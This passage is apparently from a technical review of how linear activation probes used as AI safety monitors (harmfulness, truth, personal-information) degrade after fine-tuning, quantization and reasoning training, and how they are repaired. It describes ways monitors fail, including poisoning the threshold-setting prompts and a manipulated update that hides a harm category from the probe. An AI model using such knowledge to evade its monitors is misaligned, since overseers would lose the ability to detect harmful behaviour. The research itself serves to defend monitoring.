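Laubrock also studied a case in which post-training helped, using Marks and Tegmark's public data, with statements of the form "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The table gives d′ for the models' own answers and for probes refitted to each model at the last prompt token. The highest possible d′ in this test is 4.54, which means all or nearly all pairs were in the right order.

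| Model | Answers, base | Answers, after SFT | Answers, final | Probe, base | Probe, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |

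Probes could read truth in every model, but four base models answered poorly, and post-training fixed this. The two Gemma base models are weaker evidence because they put only 18% and 25% of their probability on "True" or "False". OLMo 3's base model already answered well, and its answers got slightly worse in the reasoning-trained version, with almost all of the decline at the SFT stage.

Laubrock takes the perfect probe scores to mean that the base models had already combined the fact with the negation but didn't use the result in their answers. The scores don't establish this, because every statement in the set contains "not".

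| Statement | Do city and country match? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Bokaro is in India | Yes | Yes |
| Bokaro is in China | No | No |
| Bokaro is not in India | Yes | No |
| Bokaro is not in China | No | Yes |

A probe trained only on statements like the last two can classify them all correctly by detecting a mismatch between city and country, even in a model that ignores "not". Training a probe on all four kinds would be a stricter test, because no weighted sum of "the places match" and "the sentence contains *not*" gives the right answer in every row. The probe could succeed only if the model had combined the two.

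Another of Laubrock's results suggests that base OLMo 2 and base Apertus mostly represented the match. Probes trained on simple statements and applied to negated ones in the same model had a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus, so they tended to rank false statements above true ones. After supervised fine-tuning, new probes trained and tested in the same way scored +0.69 and +3.05. Poulis and colleagues found a similar reversal across the layers of a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where probes trained on simple statements got negated ones backwards in layers 4 to 10 but generalised well from the middle layers on. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore have led OLMo 2 and Apertus to go from representing the match to representing whether the whole statement is true. That would be a change in representation, not only in readout.

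Patching supports this for OLMo 2. Inserting the SFT model's activations at the statement's tokens into layer 12 of the base model transferred 82% of the improvement. The layers above were still the base model's, so its existing readout worked once the statement's representation had changed. The share was still 75% when the statement came before the question, so the change doesn't depend on the model knowing the task while it processes the statement. The same patch transferred at most 23% of the improvement in Apertus, 19% in Gemma 3 4B and 45% in Gemma 3 12B. In all four models, the activations after the statement carried the improvement from about the middle of the network upwards.

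### Two thousand labelled judgments

Laubrock tested whether training data can determine how a model reads out what it represents by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations from its original SFT data. The training data for some versions also included 1,994 authorship judgments of German news articles, with either correct or random labels. The table gives the answers' d′, averaged over three training runs.

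| Texts judged | No added judgments | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Correct labels made the answers much better on three kinds of text but worse than chance on the fourth. On the last three kinds of text, a version trained to judge the articles' topics did no better at authorship than the version with no added judgments, so practice at judging texts does not explain the effect of correct labels.

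Text probes transferred between the base and fine-tuned models with a loss of at most 0.02, apart from one value of 0.15. At the answer position (the last token), the loss on newspaper segments was 0.22 without added judgments, 2.09 with correct labels and 0.86 with random ones. Random labels therefore changed the activations at this position considerably without improving the answers. A fixed probe's loss there can show that the activations have changed, but not whether the model has learned anything useful.

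The failure on chats allowed a sharper test. Laubrock fitted a probe to the base model's activations on news articles and used it to score the chats. If training on correct labels had taught the model to read out a distinction that the base model already represented, the probe's scores should predict the fine-tuned model's answers, including the wrong ones. The rank correlation between scores and answers was 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. Classifiers that used only words or character sequences from the same articles predicted the answers less well, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.43 respectively. This is the study's best evidence that fine-tuning changed how the model reads out an existing representation, because the base model's activations predicted the fine-tuned model's answers on individual texts.

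It doesn't explain why ordinary post-training made authorship judgments worse. The version without added judgments stayed close to the base model, while OLMo 2's official SFT version fell to about −0.5 on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Laubrock searched the official data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true or false, but none to judge authorship. This fits the idea that models get better at a judgment when their training data contain valid examples of it, but it's only a correlation.

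### Does the change stay in the readout?

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, found further evidence that position matters. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on 12 behaviours, using small add-on weight updates. They then copied each fine-tuned model's KV cache, the stored information that later tokens access through attention, into the original model. Habits such as always replying in German generally transferred, and dispositions such as giving harmful advice largely did too. Transfer increased most at the system prompt, the chat template and the last prompt token. Skills such as converting spelling to pronunciation mostly didn't transfer, which suggests that they depend on the new weights while the model writes its answer.

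This distinction matters for reasoning training, which may teach both habits and skills. In the two Qwen models, the habit of writing out reasoning even when told not to transferred through the prompt. If mathematical skill behaves like the other skills, a probe on the prompt could transfer perfectly while the model gets much better at mathematics. Loos and Eberle did not test this possibility. They also found that full fine-tuning made the habits less dependent on the stored information.

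Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested whether an instruction-tuned model's upper layers work on its base model's activations, as they should if post-training changed only the readout in the upper layers. Zhou took the first token on which the two models disagreed and measured the preference for the instruction-tuned model's choice, in logits (raw scores for possible next tokens). Across five pairs of models, swapping in the instruction-tuned model's upper layers raised this preference by 0.76 when the lower layers came from the base model and by 2.44 when they came from the instruction-tuned model. Most of the upper layers' effect therefore depended on changes in the lower layers.

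On mathematics problems, the mathematics model OpenMath2 was the only one of seven successors of Llama-3.1-8B whose upper layers worked about as well on the base model's activations as on its own. The upper layers of others, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, lost much of their effect when given the base model's activations, so distillation had changed the computation below layer 19 in ways that the upper layers relied on. Yet Tsatsos's fixed harmfulness probe lost little accuracy on the distilled model, which shows that the direction a particular probe reads can stay usable even when the lower layers change in ways that matter for the output.

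## Why fixed probes go stale, and how they are repaired

Probes can also fail after far less training than distillation. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested fixed probes after the routine changes that companies make to deployed models, and found that light fine-tuning damaged many of them. Tsatsos's harmfulness probes lost almost no performance after distillation on 800,000 samples, so the amount of training can't be the only reason probes go stale.

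### Twelve routine updates

Duan fitted four kinds of logistic regression probe to two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes read the last token of a prompt in chat format. One detects harmful requests, another personal information, and a third high-stakes situations in synthetic prompts. The fourth, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, separates XSTest's safe prompts from its unsafe ones.

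Five of the twelve updates are forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. The other seven use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a light form of fine-tuning that keeps each original weight matrix W and adds a trained correction:

W′ = W + BA

B has only 16 columns and A only 16 rows, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix requires training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Duan trained three of these corrections, called adapters, for each model to teach general instruction following, safety behaviour and the removal of personal information. Duan tested each adapter as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The last update, QLoRA, trains a safety adapter on a model already quantized to four bits.

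Each test combines a model, a probe, an update, one of six layers and one of five random subsamples of the probe's training data. Three quantized versions of Gemma were unavailable, which left 2,520 tests.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Cells losing at least 0.05 | Cells ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
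| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

These percentages are less precise than the number of cells makes them look, because all 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight trained adapters, four per model, and the five subsamples share most of their data. Still, the gap between quantization and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models.

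The concept matters almost as much as the kind of update.

| Probe | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in detection at 1% false alarms | Cells losing at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3 points | 7.9% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −12 points | 21.0% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10 points | 35.9% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57.1% |

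A third of each probe's cells involve only quantization, so the last column understates the effect of fine-tuning. The personal-information probe had 360 large drops (0.05 or more). Quantization caused only 16 across all four probes, so at least 344 of this probe's 420 fine-tuning cells (82%) had large drops. By the same counts, the share for refusal-compliance is at most 12%.

Duan suggests that personal information may occupy directions along which activations vary little, where fine-tuning can easily displace it. Some of the adapters were also trained directly to change how the models handle such text. But safety training left the refusal-compliance probe mostly intact, so training a model on the subject that a probe reads doesn't always damage the probe.

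None of the twelve updates is reasoning training. The adapters were trained on example answers, which makes them closer to distillation than to RLVR, but distillation uses far more data and long chains of reasoning. Duan's probes were also originally trained on instruction-tuned models rather than base models. Developers therefore can't use the percentages to predict how often a probe will fail on a reasoning model, but the results do show that a small change to the weights can break a probe. Developers also have no reason to assume that reasoning training is as harmless as quantization, because distillation and RLVR are meant to change a model's outputs, while quantization is designed to preserve them.

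### Drift or erasure

When Duan refitted probes in 42 cells, the new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUC that the fixed probes had lost. At that rate, a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 would return to about 0.948. Most of the information was therefore still linearly readable, and the fixed probes failed because the direction encoding it had changed. Wu and Wei likewise found lower error when they refitted truth probes to post-trained models.

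However, further training can also erase the signal that probes detect. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained the small language model Pythia-160M with an extra objective that made it easy for linear probes to detect which of 64 words had recently appeared, then continued ordinary training without that objective. After 2,000 steps, the AUC of newly fitted probes had fallen from at least 0.98 to about 0.80, close to the level in a model that never had the extra objective. Refitting can't repair such a loss because these probes had already been refitted.

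### Realignment without labels

If the information has only moved, a developer can try to map the new activations back to where the old probe expects them. The procedure needs both models, or stored activations from the old one, and a set of prompts that nobody has to label:

1. Run the same prompts through the old and new models and record both activations at the probe's layer.
2. Fit a map A that turns each new activation h′ into an estimate of the old activation h.
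3. For each prompt to be monitored, compute h′ in the new model and apply A.
4. Score the result with the old probe's weights and offset.

The same map works for every probe at that layer and position. If A is linear, the score is w·(Ah′) + b, which equals (Aᵀw)·h′ + b. The developer can therefore compute the new weights, Aᵀw, once and use them like any other probe weights.

Suppose an old probe has weights (1, −1) and no offset, and an update turns every activation (x, y) into (x + y, y). A safe prompt with the old activation (1, 2) scored −1. Its new activation is (3, 2), which scores +1, so the probe now flags it. Two unlabelled prompts are enough here to find the map from new activations back to old ones. Their old activations are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and their new ones are (2, 0) and (1, 1), so the map turns (x, y) into (x − y, y). It returns (3, 2) to (1, 2), which restores the score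 of −1. Applying the weights (1, −2) directly to the new activations gives the same scores.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. The fixed probe was still good enough in 105 of them, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but the results exceeded it. For personal information, the fixed probe lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model. The harmfulness probe returned to at least 0.954, compared with 0.951 originally. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on pairing the two models' activations on the same prompt.

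*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) used unlabelled neutral text to move probes between six models from four families, and found that a map that reproduces activations more accurately doesn't always transfer a probe better. One possible reason is that the probe relies on a direction along which the data vary little, as with the sentiment maps.

### More than a rotation

Dingeto also examined what kind of map is needed to repair probes, using small transformers trained on synthetic stories. The performance of probes fitted to one of these models fell to near chance within 1,500 more training steps. An affine map fitted to about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations fully restored it.

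Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Full recovery also needed a non-rotational change of rank roughly 16 to 64, meaning that it acted along that many independent directions. Maps of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost nothing. The update in the example above isn't a rotation, because it turns (0, 1) into the longer vector (1, 1), and rotations don't change lengths.

However, only one of the three pairs of models in this analysis consisted of an earlier and a later version of the same model. The other two consisted of models trained separately from different random starting points, which may differ more than two versions of one model do. Nobody has done the same analysis on a base model and its reasoning-trained successor.

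### Coordinates relative to anchors

Realignment needs a new map after every update. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, replace the coordinates instead. They choose a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, and describe each activation by its angle to each anchor's activation:

coordinate for anchor a = arccos( h(x)·h(a) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(a)‖) )

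With 300 anchors, every prompt has 300 coordinates, regardless of the model's size. Suppose anchors A and B have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), a prompt has activation (1, 1), and an update rotates the whole space by 30°.

| Situation | Angle to A | Angle to B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 45° | 45° |
| After it, with anchors run through the new model | 45° | 45° |
| After it, with the old anchor activations | 75° | 15° |

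Running the anchors through the new model cancels the rotation exactly, so one would expect this step to be essential.

Bakker and Louizos tested the method on XSTest with Qwen2.5 models they had fine-tuned on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. Their best version joins the activations from six layers into one vector before measuring the angles. The table gives each model's average loss of AUC across four fine-tuning set-ups, in points out of 100.

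| Model | Ordinary probes | Anchored probes, one layer | Anchored probe, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.0 to 7.4 | 3.3 to 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 to 8.1 | 6.5 to 13.0 | 0.1 to 1.2 |

The six-layer version clearly helped, and much of the benefit may come from combining layers, since the ordinary probes in the comparison each read only one. It probably did not help by cancelling a rotation. These results use the old anchor activations, and running the anchors through the updated model did not reliably improve the results. In one set-up on the smaller model, doing so raised the six-layer probe's loss from 3.6 points to 6.5. On the larger model, anchored probes that read one layer did worse than ordinary ones.

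Anchored probes also work between separately trained models, though not always. One probe was trained to predict from the first 128 tokens whether a math solution would be correct. Its AUC was only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. GPT-OSS differs from the source models in much more than its reasoning training, so the failure can't be attributed to that training.

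### When the AUC holds and the threshold fails

All of these repairs aim to restore AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim set the thresholds of harmfulness probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept both the probes and the thresholds fixed through 16 updates between public models. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for 18 tests in all. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes would have counted as stale under Duan's AUC criteria.

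The table shows seven of the tests. The first three use one set of prompts (Aegis 2.0) and the rest another (WildGuardMix).

| Update | False-alarm rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to instruct | 2.2 | 41% → 54% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
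| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, DPO to RLVR | 1.06 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, DPO to RLVR | 0.91 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table's ratio is slightly different because it is averaged over many random splits of the prompts. On a service that receives 100,000 harmless requests a day, false alarms would rise from about 1,000 to about 15,000. The failure in the fourth row is more dangerous because the probe missed most harmful prompts while its AUC barely changed.

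Such large changes are possible because a strict threshold lies in the tail of the score distribution. If the scores of harmless prompts are Gaussian, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If every score then rises by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate increases to 9.2%, or to 13.4% if the spread also grows by a fifth. With a threshold set for 5%, the same rise without the extra spread gives a rate of 26%, which is about five times the target, compared with nine times for the 1% threshold.

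Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and spread together predicted the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 tests across layers. The change in the mean alone did so in 73%.

A probe can fail even when only a small part of an activation's movement lies along the probe's direction. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on either general instructions or safety data. Safety training moved the average harmless prompt's activation by 51 units and general training moved it by 29, with each coordinate measured in its own standard deviations. Both movements were almost at right angles to the probe, with cosines of 0.041 and −0.001, so their components along it were about 2.1 and −0.04. At the worst layer, the false-alarm rate was 21 times its target after safety training and 1.6 times its target after general training. Training for 100 or 400 steps did not make the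 damage worse.

In the last two rows of the table, which isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, probes fitted after DPO kept their AUC and threshold through the RLVR stage of two chat models. This is reassuring, but neither stage was meant to produce long chains of reasoning, and RLVR had changed OLMo 2's behaviour little in Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests. Most of the movement in OLMo 2 came earlier, between the base model and the SFT model, although the prompt format also changed at that point. Heidari and colleagues saw the same pattern in the direction for evaluation awareness. According to Shire and Kim, an anonymous 2026 submission, *Fighting the Drift*, applied fixed probes across the post-training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B and also found that most of the gap to a refitted probe appeared after supervised fine-tuning. So if a reasoning model goes through supervised fine-tuning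 before reinforcement learning, a probe fitted between the two stages is probably safer than one fitted to the base model.

### Repairing the threshold

Resetting the threshold takes one pass of stored harmless prompts through the new model. Shire and Kim used 1,000 prompts and reset the threshold so that 1% of them scored above it. This brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests where they tried it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) uses 100 harmless prompts and a 5% target for a similar repair after fine-tuning on a few samples.

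The threshold's accuracy depends on the number of prompts used to set it. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold depends on roughly the tenth-highest score, and the true rate will typically be within about 0.3 percentage points of the target. With 100 prompts, it would depend on a single prompt's score.

A reset doesn't always restore the old detection rate, either. After the Mistral update that raised false alarms the most, the reset probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update. The stored prompts also need protection. If an attacker adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the set of 1,000, those ten use up the whole 1% allowance and push the threshold above every harmless prompt's score, so the probe catches less than 2% of harmful requests.

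Probes still need a reset after realignment. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of realignment map on three groups of nine updates each. With ridge regression, the false-alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 after every update. With a pure rotation, it was off by that much after six, four and three of the nine updates in the respective groups. According to Shire and Kim's summary, *Fighting the Drift* found that realignment closed much of the gap in AUC but sometimes left a probe worse than before.

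### Why the studies disagree

Duan's large losses and Tsatsos's small ones come from studies that differ in much more than the training.

| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Instruction-tuned | Base |
| Training | Small adapters | Distillation on 800,000 samples |
| Concepts | Four | Harmfulness |
| Position | Last token of the prompt | Average of the last eight tokens |
| Format | Chat template | Raw text |
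| Layer | Six fixed layers, all counted | Chosen for accuracy on the base model |

Much of the disagreement between Duan and Tsatsos comes from the concept being probed. When Duan varied the concept but kept the models and updates the same, the share of large losses differed sevenfold between concepts. The two studies nearly agree on their most similar task. Duan's refusal-compliance probe, the most stable of the four, used the same XSTest prompts as Tsatsos and had a median loss of only 0.005.

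That can't be the full explanation, because Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest and Qwen2.5-7B, and their ordinary probes lost 5 to 8 points. They reported means over layers, while Duan reported medians. If five layers lose 0.005 and a sixth loses 0.35, the median loss is 0.005 and the mean is 0.06. Bakker and Louizos's refusal training may also have been more disruptive than Duan's.

How much a probe's AUC falls depends heavily on its layer, and also on how the probe is fitted. At the layers Shire and Kim had selected on the old model, AUC fell by at most 0.006, but at other layers it fell by up to 0.106. With a weaker penalty on large weights, the largest fall was 0.157.

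Laubrock's comparison within single prompts has already shown that position matters. Duan compared the prompt with the model's response in 12 cells and found a loss of 0.030 on the prompt and 0.082 on the response. The larger loss on the response is a reason for caution when applying a base model's probe to a chain of reasoning. When Shire and Kim used the last token of the template instead of averaging over the user's message, a gain of 0.003 in AUC from base to SFT in OLMo 2 became a loss of 0.048, though they had also selected a new layer.

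The template's effect is less clear, since it increased a truth probe's losses in only one of the two models Nutter and colleagues compared. No one has tested harmfulness probes on distilled models both with and without the template.

The amount of data used to fit the probe is an unlikely explanation. Duan's most stable probe had the smallest training set, and Tsatsos's probes were trained on only about 400 prompts, though neither study varied the amount of data alone. Shire and Kim couldn't explain why their own adapters caused a median loss of about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's 0.037. Running both protocols on the same distilled and LoRA-tuned models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the training itself.

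### Checks for a transferred probe

These results suggest the following checks for anyone who reuses a probe on a reasoning-trained successor:

1. **Keep the measurement the same.** Use the same layer, token position and standardisation constants as before. Test both the old and the new model with the prompt format that the deployed model will receive.
2. **Count false alarms at the actual threshold.** Run at least 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model if the target is 1%. Store the prompts themselves, since old scores are no use here.
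3. **Include harmless prompts that sound harmful.** When Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave way to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's general false-alarm rate rose by only 17%, but it flagged XSTest's safe prompts more than twice as often.
4. **Measure detection on labelled harmful prompts, separately for each category.** In one of Shire and Kim's experiments, a deliberately manipulated update hid one category of harm from the probe while the overall AUC and estimated false-alarm rate looked normal. A secret set of 47 to 99 labelled prompts per category exposed it.
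5. **Refit a probe on some of the labelled examples.** If the refitted probe does much better on the rest, try realignment. If both do badly, try other layers and positions before concluding that the information is gone.
6. **Repair the direction first and the threshold second.** Reset the threshold after any realignment, using harmless prompts from the same population as the original ones, and then measure detection again.
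7. **Repeat the checks after each stage of training.** A developer with many probes can start with those most likely to fail. Duan's statistical model ranked the losses from an unfamiliar type of update with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for simple averages of past results. On an unfamiliar language model its advantage was only 0.03, so it can help set the order of the checks but can't replace them.
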